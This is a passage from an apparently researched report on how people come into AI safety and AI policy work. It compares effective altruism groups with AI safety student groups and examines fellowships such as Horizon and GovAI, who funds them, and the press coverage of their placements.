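Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If the 80% rate from MATS applied to all of them, 1,600 to 2,000 would go on to work in AI safety, more than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Either the field is growing extremely fast, or many of these fellows will not find jobs in it.

Policy programmes have fewer places. Zurek found roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guesses that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year.

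Employers don't seem to want most of the extra researchers yet. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that they were extremely selective about juniors because experienced researchers were scarce. With few people to supervise newcomers, they look for ones who can work independently from the start. Zurek expects the need for junior researchers to keep falling as AI systems improve. This is another reason not to apply the old MATS rate to the fellows of 2026.

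Outside technical research, the requirements look easier to meet. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running leading organisations. Several said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach someone who was talented, or who had one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI safety to get hired. They also urged applicants to publish their work. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

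A software engineer or civil servant could meet these requirements without any contact with effective altruism, which fits Bergal's impression that more people now come to AI safety directly. But the requirements reflect whom 38 leaders said they would like to hire, which is weaker evidence than a record of whom they hired. Zurek thinks that generalists, such as operations staff, still have the best chance of a first job through people they know, because few programmes train them. Barnes recommends EA Global as a place to meet employers, so someone who learned about AI risk from the news could still depend on an EA event for their first job.

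80,000 Hours is trying to reach people outside effective altruism, and its marketing staff have been looking for those whose first interest is AI. The first long video on its new channel about AI, released in July 2025, had 5.1 million views by the time of the organisation's review that year. A viewer who goes on to work in the field would have come to it partly through an organisation that effective altruists built, but might never have heard of effective altruism.

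80,000 Hours (2026) wrote in an August job advertisement that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database. Neither a call with an adviser nor any other record had brought them to its headhunters' attention. Some of them had surely read its articles or listened to its podcast, so this doesn't mean that half had no contact with the organisation.

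## EA groups and AI safety groups at the same universities

Some universities have both an EA group and an AI safety group recruiting from the same students, so the two routes into AI safety are easier to compare there than across the whole field. The best-documented case is Harvard and MIT in the academic year 2022–23. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), Kuhan Jeyapragasan drew on this case to argue that organisers who could do either job well would usually achieve more by running AI safety groups, assuming that reducing existential risk from AI is the best way to do good. He had run Stanford's EA group before helping to run MIT's AI safety group, so he knew both kinds of group well but was also defending a switch he had made himself.

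### What the groups ran in 2022

Students started the Harvard AI Safety Team, later renamed the AI Safety Student Team, in spring 2022. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) reports that within three months it had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. These figures don't show that the group changed anyone's mind, because the organisers had written individually to people they knew were interested and used "considering career in alignment" as a rough test for admission.

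In the autumn, the Harvard group and its counterpart, MIT AI Alignment, opened up to many more students. Their organisers published the results around the start of December, in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022):

| Activity at Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | People |
|---|---|
| Applied for the introductory course | More than 230 |
| Enrolled in it, in 13 weekly reading groups | About 130 |
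| Still attending when the organisers wrote | About 60 |
| Joined a reading group on AI governance | 15, of whom 14 continued |
| Worked with a research mentor | 20 |
| Went to at least one of two retreats | 85 |

The rows overlap, and the 85 people at the retreats included discussion leaders and guests from AI companies and Open Philanthropy. The organisers advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem that also mattered a great deal. The people who kept coming included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science.

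Nobody seems to have published comparable numbers for the EA groups at the two universities, so we have detailed figures for the AI safety groups but almost none for the EA groups. Harvard's EA group offers a seven-week course of readings and discussions about how to do good. In the semester before the AI safety group began, organisers at Harvard also gave out copies of *The Precipice* and held reading groups and weekly dinners about existential risk. We don't know how many students took part in any of this.

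### Applications, skills and careers

Jeyapragasan estimated that MIT's AI safety programmes got about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. This is the only published figure comparing the two kinds of group. He thought the gap was even wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen winners or top performers in international competitions, such as science olympiads, and students with significant research experience engaged with the AI safety programmes, and very few with the EA ones. He thought Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge showed roughly the same pattern, with slightly smaller ratios, but he described all these observations as anecdotal.

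There is even less evidence about careers. The organisers reported that several participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to go into alignment research or a related field such as policy. They did not give a number, and such feelings are likely to be strongest at a retreat. They also did not report how many participants later took jobs in AI safety, and three months was too early to know.

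The MIT ratio is also a ratio of applications, and attrition from the AI safety programmes was significantly higher at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers thought the reasons might include a late start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and an MIT-specific dislike of reading groups. If, for example, 250 students applied to the AI safety group and 50 to the EA group, and 30% of the first and 60% of the second stayed to the end, the groups would finish with 75 and 30 people, and the ratio would fall from five to one to two and a half to one.

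An AI safety group with five times as many applicants as the EA group would send more people into AI safety if its applicants were, on average, more than a fifth as likely to enter the field. That condition isn't demanding, because many EA group applicants care mostly about global poverty or animals. MIT's AI safety group quite likely sent more people into the field than its EA group did, and its lead in technical skills was probably real. But the condition could still fail if most of the extra applicants only wanted to learn about AI, while the few who found AI safety through the EA group were unusually committed.

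Jeyapragasan raised a version of this doubt himself, that strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes than he believed. He also expected that many of the people who would achieve the most would be those who got into EA and later switched to AI, and who would not have joined an AI safety group at first.

### ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX

FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Either event could have affected the comparison, but neither can explain the 230 applications for the autumn course. The course was in its eighth week when the organisers wrote about it, so the first reading groups must have started by about early October. But the MIT ratio covers the whole academic year, so some of the MIT applications may have come in after both events.

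The release of ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made the course much bigger the following term. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and about 50 other students in its fellowship programme. That is fewer than the 130 who had enrolled in the autumn, though the two figures may not measure the same thing, and second-term courses usually attract fewer people.

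The effect of FTX on EA groups is easier to see, at least outside Harvard and MIT. About 291 people completed introductory EA courses run by Dutch university groups in 2022 and about 212 did in 2023, a fall of 27%, according to figures James Herbert gave in the discussion of *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (2024). Organisers had told him that there was far less interest in EA programmes but a lot in AI safety ones. If MIT's EA group lost the same share of its applicants, the ratio there would have been about 3.6 to one without that loss, instead of five to one. A fall of that size would therefore explain part of the gap but not most of it.

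Other measures of interest in EA fell too. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) reports that the EA newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month afterwards. New pledges to give away part of one's income dropped by about 70%. These figures cover the whole movement, and they can't separate the effect of FTX from other changes in the same months. Jeyapragasan thought students at top universities cared less about FTX than he had expected, and that most saw it as a story about cryptocurrency.

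The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025 at each level of involvement. A comparison made in 2023 therefore reflects EA groups during a temporary decline.

### The organisers, the novelty and the students

Unusual effort went into the AI safety groups in 2022. More than a dozen organisers each put in over ten hours a week, and several worked on the groups nearly full time. All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the topic, and most were PhD students. Participants at Harvard got food, printed readings and an office to work in. Jeyapragasan's phrase "similar levels of outreach" refers to how widely the two MIT groups advertised, so we can't tell from it whether the EA programmes were as well staffed or as attractive to students who had heard of them.

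The groups also had financial support. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists grants of $387,741, $550,000 and $1.17 million to an organisation that supports both groups, although not all of this money can have arrived in time for the first year.

Extra support can raise applications to EA groups too. CEA tried giving some EA groups early mentoring, a planning retreat and other help. *Joris P's quick takes* (2024) reported that these groups averaged 32 applications for their introductory courses in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. CEA lacked full data for the earlier year, and two of the groups had started from zero, so part of the rise may come from new groups getting established. Still, if better support can double a group's applications, a fivefold gap between two groups may be due in good part to who was running them.

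Some of those organisers had come from EA. If an able organiser leaves an EA group to start an AI safety group, the EA group gets worse and the AI safety group gets better, so comparing the two counts the move twice. *Why EA Community building* (2023), which argues for EA groups, warns that if all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other could become irrelevant or disappear. Jeyapragasan himself made such a move, though it was between universities. Nobody has published a list of who ran each group before and after 2022, so we can't tell how much this mattered at Harvard and MIT.

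Novelty probably helped the AI safety groups in their first year, but it can't explain everything since. The Harvard group, now called AISST, counted more than 24 papers and policy works that its members had released since the start of June 2024 (AISST, 2024). MAIA, the MIT group, still runs workshops with Harvard every semester. Both groups have outlasted many of the students who started them, which answers one of the doubts people had in 2023. But EA groups have lasted too, so this doesn't show which kind of group recruits better.

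The most serious difficulty may be that technical students who join an AI safety group often cared about the subject already. Two students at the University of British Columbia started an AI safety group in 2024 and asked participants in their technical course whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, reports 22 anonymous answers from the first session and 16 from the last. The two sets of answers differed little. The true effect may have been even smaller, because the people who dropped out were probably less committed than those who stayed, and their leaving would raise the average even if nobody changed their mind. Josh had expected strong arguments about AI risk to be enough to redirect many students, and took the result as evidence against this.

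After an AI safety course at Georgia Tech in 2022, about 15 of the 33 participants planned to work in the field, according to *AI safety university groups* (2022), but there is no figure for how many had planned to before the course.

### Where one kind of group ends and the other begins

Georgia Tech's EA group ran the university's AI safety course, which makes it hard to say whether to credit EA recruitment or AI safety recruitment for the participants. About 30 of the 33 had no previous contact with the group, but it was only about six months old when the course began, so few students could have had much contact with it. Those 30 might not have come to a general EA event, but they learned about AI safety from effective altruists.

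This arrangement was normal at the time. *AI safety university groups* lists 17 groups with significant AI safety activities in 2022, and 14 of them were EA groups, though one of the 14 shared its entry with an AI safety group. The comparison at Harvard and MIT therefore dates from a period when the two kinds of group were separating.

The founders of the Harvard group credited much of their success to an earlier semester of outreach about existential risk, which had produced people who wanted to join. One reader asked how the group would have done without that first stage. The question matters because a newer group can easily look efficient if an older one has already found its members.

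The overlap among ordinary participants may be small. Someone at Carnegie Mellon wrote in reply to Jeyapragasan that most people who came to AI safety events there did not come to EA events. At UBC, the AI safety group's founders looked for fellow organisers in the university's EA club, among other places, and their course drew 58 applications in its first term, far more than they had expected. It seems plausible that effective altruists were common among the people who started AI safety groups and much less common among those who later joined.

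### The case for general EA groups

*Why EA Community building* argues that EA groups, by asking how to do the most good, attract talented people who would never sign up for a course on AI, while AI safety groups attract people who would be bored or put off by that question. It also cites Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which 42% of respondents mentioned a local EA group. And if AI turns out to be less dangerous than effective altruists expect, EA groups will still have produced people who can work on other problems.

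In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Arden Koehler (2025), who runs 80,000 Hours' website, gives the fullest argument that EA matters for AI itself. Koehler argues that the field needs people who keep reconsidering what they are doing, because nobody yet knows which efforts will help. Advanced AI would also raise moral questions that common sense can't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights. Money, power and fashion will tempt people who work on AI to act wrongly, and a community that rewards moral behaviour can help them resist. Koehler thinks EA is better at all this than the AI safety community, which has become more professional and less inclined to reopen basic questions.

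Koehler considers the objection that plans for making AI safe are now taking shape, so such flexible people are less needed. Koehler replies that concerns such as the use of AI to seize power have surfaced only recently, and researchers are still working out what the problem is. If this is right, EA groups could be especially valuable for bringing people into neglected work, such as the welfare of digital minds, that a course on technical alignment may hardly mention. A headcount of the AI safety workforce would not show this, because it counts a person who opens up a new problem the same as the tenth person to join an established team.

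The evidence for these claims is mostly observations by well-placed people. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy replied to Koehler that effective altruists still outperform others in AI safety, person for person, for example in founding new research agendas. Another reply listed a dozen or so prominent figures in AI safety who hold values common in EA, even if some of them would not use the label. A critic answered that this was close to circular, because if effective altruists decide which work counts as most important and then steer people towards it, we should expect to find effective altruists doing it.

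In the same discussion, Ben West said that in his experience, effective altruists usually make up less than 25% of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the scrappiest and least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on. These are one person's impressions, and he would naturally have worked on projects with many effective altruists. But the size of the gap suggests that any single figure for EA's share of the workforce would hide big differences between employers.

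Holly Elmore disagreed with Koehler much more fundamentally. She described EA's work on AI safety as "a talent program for Anthropic" and doubted that growing the movement would teach anyone to think flexibly, because she thought it had settled on working with AI companies and would not reconsider. Both could be partly right, since a group may teach people to question everything and still send most of them to the same few employers.

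### What leaders and experts wanted in 2023

In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or fund EA organisations, asked about separate EA and AI safety student groups in two surveys. One survey went to 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 responded (Justen, Base and Li, 2023). Most agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate groups, but respondents were unsure about the top 100.

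The other survey went to people invited to the forum, and 41 of 45 answered. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), their average response was 5.4 on whether the top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups. They also tended to agree that most outreach about AI safety should leave out EA ideas, and that most outreach about EA should include AI safety.

These answers are not evidence that AI safety groups recruit better. Most of those groups were at most about a year old, and respondents were relying on much the same anecdotes as everyone else. Jeyapragasan was himself invited to the forum. CEA staff also chose which experts to ask, and Justen and colleagues warn that the staff were less likely to know experts who thought badly of EA. This matters most for another of their findings, that most respondents thought engaging with EA generally improved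 people's work on AI safety.

Separate EA and AI safety groups became more common, and more organisations began supporting them. Open Philanthropy handed funding of EA groups to CEA, and later handed most of its funding of university AI safety groups to Kairos. Different organisations now probably hold the records for the two kinds of group, which makes the groups harder to compare than they would have been in 2022.

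### Students who go on to make AI more powerful

An AI safety group may also lead people into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. The founders of the Harvard group acknowledged this risk in their first announcement. One of the organisers later warned that any course about AI will attract people who are excited by the technology and don't care much about safety. He advised spending the first weeks on safety so that these people would leave before the technical material. ChatGPT and its successors have presumably made such people more common.

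The discussion under Jeyapragasan's post contains several guesses about the size of the problem, but they are not all estimates of the same thing. Jeyapragasan thought that recruitment might do more good than harm even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, because capabilities work already received so much money and attention that a few more people would make little difference. This was a guess about how bad the ratio could get before the groups became harmful, and he thought the real ratio was much better.

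One commenter replied that the real figure was one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers, with a central guess of 20, but added "I don't really trust my numbers though." Another said they would be surprised if the harm was that small. Others said they knew people who had gone into capabilities work after completing AI safety programmes and either failing to find a safety job or deciding against one. One commenter had heard MATS participants joke about having to go into capabilities work too.

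| Capabilities researchers per safety researcher | Where the figure comes from | Capabilities share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | Central guess for university AI safety groups | 5% |
| 1 to 8 | A MATS commenter's figure for its alumni, from 2026 | 11% |
| 10 to 1 | Jeyapragasan's rough limit for the groups to be worthwhile | 91% |

The MATS figure probably doesn't apply to student groups, because most people who take an introductory course may end up in neither kind of work.

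The guess of 1 to 20 was meant to describe the difference the groups make. It was based on the argument that students who join are usually already interested in AI, so a student who would have built AI systems anyway doesn't count toward the harm a group does. That is reasonable, but by the same argument, a student who would have worked on safety anyway doesn't count toward the good it does. The survey at UBC suggests there may be many such students.

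A similar dispute came up in 2026, when a reader asked how Kairos would stop its programmes from helping AI companies to move faster. An organiser of an AI safety group replied that training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worth it, because safety has far fewer people. For example, if there were 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, adding 100 of each would double the number working on safety but raise the number working on capabilities by only 11%. The reader was not satisfied, and suggested that AI companies may need a certain amount of safety work before they can go faster, in which case even the extra safety researchers could speed up the development of more powerful AI. A better count of where alumni go would not settle the matter by itself, because the two sides disagree about how AI progress works.

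### AI safety groups since 2023

By November 2022, about 30 university groups had significant AI safety activities, roughly twice as many as earlier that year. The growth has continued. Kairos (2026) reports that its programme for organisers of AI safety groups went from 15 people a semester to more than 100 in about two years.

Kairos also checked how many people from its past programmes were working in AI safety. It had an AI agent search for everyone in its programme data, then checked by hand whether each person found had a full-time job at an organisation it considered serious about AI safety. About 80 did, equal to about 7% of McAleese's 2025 count of the whole field, although the field has grown since. Kairos calls the figure conservative, and it doesn't depend on survey responses.

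Kairos believes that its programmes deserve most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80, partly because many of those people had no contact with other AI safety programmes. An EA group, a book or a friend may still have influenced them. The 80 also include people from SPAR, a part-time research programme that Kairos runs, and Kairos did not publish separate figures for people who came through student groups. It also did not publish the total number of participants, so we can't calculate what share found jobs.

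The two universities with the most recent figures had quite different results. At UBC, more than 50 people took part in the AI safety group's programmes in its first year. Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had helped cause at least some of those careers. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026), in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, reported that more than 15 members had gone into AI safety roles in a single year. They called it an outlier year, which is a reason not to expect the same from other groups, or from Georgia Tech every year.

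Applications have become an even less reliable measure than they were in 2022. SPAR received 2,400 applications in one round and 6,000 in another six months later. Many applicants said that recent news about AI had sparked their interest, and Kairos found that good applications had increased more slowly than the total. Applications to a student group could therefore double without the group doing anything differently, so repeating the MIT comparison in 2026 would partly measure how often AI had been in the news.

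People also seem to be moving into the field faster. Kairos used to think that the most promising people in its programmes would take one to three years to start doing valuable work, and now estimates five to nine months. The estimate covers only the top tenth of SPAR participants and roughly the top third of the organisers Kairos supports, but it suggests that a study of student groups could produce its first results fairly soon.

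No published study seems to have followed the members of an EA group and an AI safety group at the same university into jobs. The roughly 130 people who enrolled at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022 would be a good place to start, since most of the undergraduates among them have probably graduated by now. Kairos's method of searching for people and then checking each one by hand would work for them and for that year's EA group members, if anyone still has the lists.

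## Where AI policy staff came from

Nearly half of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025 worked in governance, policy or advocacy, but the surveys contain much less information about them than about technical researchers. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, and Open Philanthropy did not publish separate results for the policy staff in its two surveys. Most of the evidence comes from fellowship programmes, which publish where they place people, and from reporters who have traced who funded those placements.

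### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, trains people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies. It then pays them to work for up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The first class started in 2022 under the name of its funder, Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy published short biographies of those first 15 fellows. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and two to Congress. Only three of the biographies, two of them for AI fellows, mention an institute devoted to existential or long-term risks. The other AI fellows included an astrophysicist from the chipmaker NVIDIA, a senior lobbyist for the American Psychological Association, and a computer scientist who had worked on algorithmic fairness.

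The biographies can't show how many fellows had EA ties. Someone who spent four years in an EA student group might well leave it out of a professional biography, and someone else could work at an institute for existential risk without being an effective altruist.

Horizon seeks applicants with expertise in a technology and doesn't require policy experience, according to the call for its 2027 class, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, provide references, and do interviews and a short paid work test. Those selected train remotely and then apply to host organisations, which decide whom to take. Horizon says it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy or government.

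We can't count all of those 100 people as part of the AI safety workforce, because some work on biosecurity and some of the AI fellows work on issues other than AI safety. For example, one fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research.

Horizon's money comes partly from effective altruists. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who were Open Philanthropy's main backers, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came from two organisations that pass on other donors' money, so the share from effective altruists could be higher.

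### GovAI and similar fellowships

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. Some fellows research a topic of their choice with a supervisor. Others work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partners. GovAI says the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving have submitted projects.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done, or were doing, at least one of nine AI safety fellowships. Of these, 118 were GovAI fellows. Fifteen of the 118 (13%) had done another fellowship first, and 12 did one afterwards. GovAI's largest overlap was with ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge (13 people), followed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or IAPS (9), and Talos, which places people in European policy (7).

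Clay inferred that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual series of AI safety programmes. That may be true, although Clay notes that people are much less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn. Fellows may also have encountered effective altruism before their first fellowship. Neither GovAI nor Horizon seems to have published how many of its fellows had been in an EA group.

### Reporters follow the money

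Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Three senators working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

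The article also traced grants to think tanks that advise the government, and most of the organisations replied:

| Organisation | Money from Open Philanthropy | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million for the first class | It pursues no particular policies and doesn't steer fellows to particular congressional offices |
| RAND | $15.5 million in 2023, for AI and biosecurity | Its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings |
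| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $97 million in 2019 and 2021 | It has full discretion over its research, and some of its staff stress AI's present harms |
| Center for a New American Security | Several grants | It takes no institutional positions and has many funders |

Senator Martin Heinrich's office replied that he decides policy and that senior aides supervise the fellow. Senator Todd Young's office replied that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI.

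The article's best evidence about recruitment is a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. The 2022 wording may still have attracted more applicants from effective altruism than a neutral advertisement would have.

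Two ethics specialists objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Open Philanthropy denied that it or its grantees had financial motives. Both Open Philanthropy and Horizon pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress, also pay for technology fellows in Congress.

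In a later article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the paper that fellows' views on effective altruism varied widely and that some were sceptical. Some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The paper said Horizon's leaders had EA ties, partly because two of them had worked at CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, is prominent in effective altruism. The same reasoning would link everyone who has worked at CSET to EA.

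Reporters in London did similar work before the government's AI summit in November 2023. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) examined the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. It described one member, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as an EA evangelist, and said he had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. The responsible department did not respond when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) looked at an adviser on leave from the investment company Entrepreneur First, whose investors included two founders of DeepMind. This connects the adviser to the AI industry but does not show whether they came through EA.

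### Who pays and who recruits

An organisation can pay someone's salary without having recruited them into the field, and it can recruit someone whose salary it never pays. These invented figures for 100 AI policy staff show how far apart the two can be:

| | Came through EA | Did not come through EA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-linked funder pays the salary | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Someone else pays the salary | 22 | 58 | 80 |
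| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A reporter who traced every salary correctly would find 20 people with EA-linked pay, but 12 of them had not come through EA. The reporter would also miss 22 of the 30 people who had come through EA. For example, a civil servant who learned about AI risk in a student group and then got a government job in the ordinary way would not appear in a funder's accounts.

The payment can still be what got someone into policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports interviews with several current and former fellows, all of whom felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. The interviews are evidence about field-building, because EA money helped create the fellowship, but they don't show that student groups or conferences brought the fellows in.

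Without Horizon, some of the offices would probably have found someone else. TechCongress placed 15 technologists in Congress in its 2026 class, according to its *Where They're Serving*, as many as the Horizon fellows the Examiner had counted in congressional offices. Other offices might have gone without a technologist, because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise. Supporters and critics both told Politico that this shortage was why the network had grown.

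It is also hard to say what share of policy staff the fellows make up. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked four agencies for records of AI staff whose salaries were paid by outside organisations. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, agencies don't have to report such assignments to the federal personnel office. So there is probably no complete list of these staff, let alone one that shows how each became interested in AI.

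### Two careers in AI governance

Catherine Brewer and Julian Hazell both make AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. In accounts that Asya Bergal published alongside the 2023 survey results, they describe EA as having had less effect on them than their employer's ties to it would suggest.

Brewer found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university and then joined Oxford's EA group. Friends there cared about AI safety, and arguing with them got Brewer interested. Someone from the group recommended the ERA fellowship. Brewer then did a GovAI fellowship, which was even more helpful, and applied to Open Philanthropy when graduating.

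Brewer guesses that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety "sped me up" by about six months. The six months refers to when Brewer began to take the subject seriously, and the delay in starting work may have been different. Brewer adds that the earlier interest led to the summer fellowship, and a student who becomes interested six months later can miss a whole year's applications. The guess also covers only the people at Oxford. It assumes Brewer would still have had 80,000 Hours and the later fellowships, so it doesn't estimate the effect of effective altruism as a whole.

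Hazell credits the GovAI fellowship and a career development grant from Coefficient Giving with making him a useful contributor much faster, though he doesn't say how much faster. He thinks he would probably have reached the field eventually anyway. Both programmes are AI safety field-building, so we can't tell from his account what EA groups or conferences did for him.

Neither of them works in government. There seem to be no published accounts of this kind from civil servants or congressional staff, who might have come to the subject very differently.

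### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute in London and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in Washington test advanced AI models for their governments. Neither seems to have published anything about how its staff came to work on AI safety.

The British institute has some apparent links to programmes that effective altruists fund. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, lists the institute first among the places they have gone to work. Asya Bergal also names it among the organisations whose recent hires could be founding programmes to bring more people into AI safety, which suggests that she sees them as part of the same pool of talent. Politico claimed in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave no count. The claim also described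 a small taskforce in its first months, so it would be a poor guide to the institute's staff in 2026.

In the United States, the press has focused mostly on a few senior people. Christiano joined what was then called the AI Safety Institute in 2024, and The Daily Beast presented this as part of a wider pattern of EA influence on the government. One appointment isn't enough to establish a pattern, and a famous alignment researcher is an unusual hire.

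The American institute has also changed so much that old information about its staff would be of little use. Fortune (2025) covered reports of job cuts there in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration forced out Collin Burns in 2026, after he had been director for four days, because of his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, says that he was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose someone else. By November 2026 the centre was called CAISSI and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it was tiny,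 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### Why officials may not mention EA

By late 2026, American officials with EA ties had good reason to keep quiet about them. In September, after several AI leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military with sanctimonious rhetoric. An under secretary called its ideology dangerous. Forlini also notes that about 70% of effective altruists lean left, which could make the label especially awkward in a Republican office.

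Burns's case suggests that people can lose jobs over their associations, although the reported problem was his former employer. Organisations have also come under pressure. In 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). A former GovAI fellow in a federal agency might reasonably wonder whether to keep the fellowship on a public profile.

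People in AI safety were wary of the label well before this. Justen and colleagues surveyed 19 AI safety experts in 2023, and a majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. Some people with close ties to the movement have never used the label. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) notes that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, but that neither its chief executive nor its president has identified as an effective altruist. They may not think the term describes them, so this need not be concealment.

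Even moderate reluctance would distort a survey. Suppose 40 of 100 officials came through EA. If half of those 40 deny it, the survey will show 20%. If half instead refuse to take part and everyone else answers honestly, it will show 25% (20 of 80). An anonymous form would help, but an official in an office of ten might still worry about being identified from their answers. Nobody seems to have measured how common such reluctance is.

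### Recruits from other professions

When MATS Research interviewed employers and funders in late 2025, those in governance said the main gap was people with both policy knowledge and direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know how agencies and Congress work, which people mostly learn on the job. Only a few of the 23 interviews were about governance, so this is a rough impression.

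The fellowships also recruit experienced people. Horizon added a senior level for its 2027 class, typically for people with at least 12 years of full-time work, with salaries starting at $190,000. A separate Horizon fellowship places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a former Foreign Office official and a law student who had worked in the US Senate. The official had also built neural networks at NASA and had just finished a GovAI fellowship.

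Horizon's intake looks broader than a few EA student groups could supply. This is much weaker evidence that the intake has changed, because Horizon's first class in 2022 already came mostly from other professions. The new senior level shows only whom Horizon hopes to attract, since its 2027 fellows have not started yet.

People who came to AI policy from another profession may still have come through effective altruism. Horizon's 2027 call appeared on a public university's careers site, but effective altruism's own website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and a doctor or engineer could have found it there. Michael Page left the law after reading an 80,000 Hours article, but a list of previous jobs would not distinguish him from other former lawyers.

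## How the studies compare, and how they divide credit for one career

The last column of this table shows what each study can measure: contact with EA, EA's influence on people's careers, entry into the field that would not have happened without EA, or entry that happened sooner because of it.

| Study | People covered | Sampling | Sponsor | Period covered | What it asked or counted | What it can answer |
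|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 people in or heading for longtermist priority work | Invitation, after nominations by advisors | Open Philanthropy | Mostly 2015–18 | What most raised your expected positive impact? | Influence, among people the funder's circle knew |
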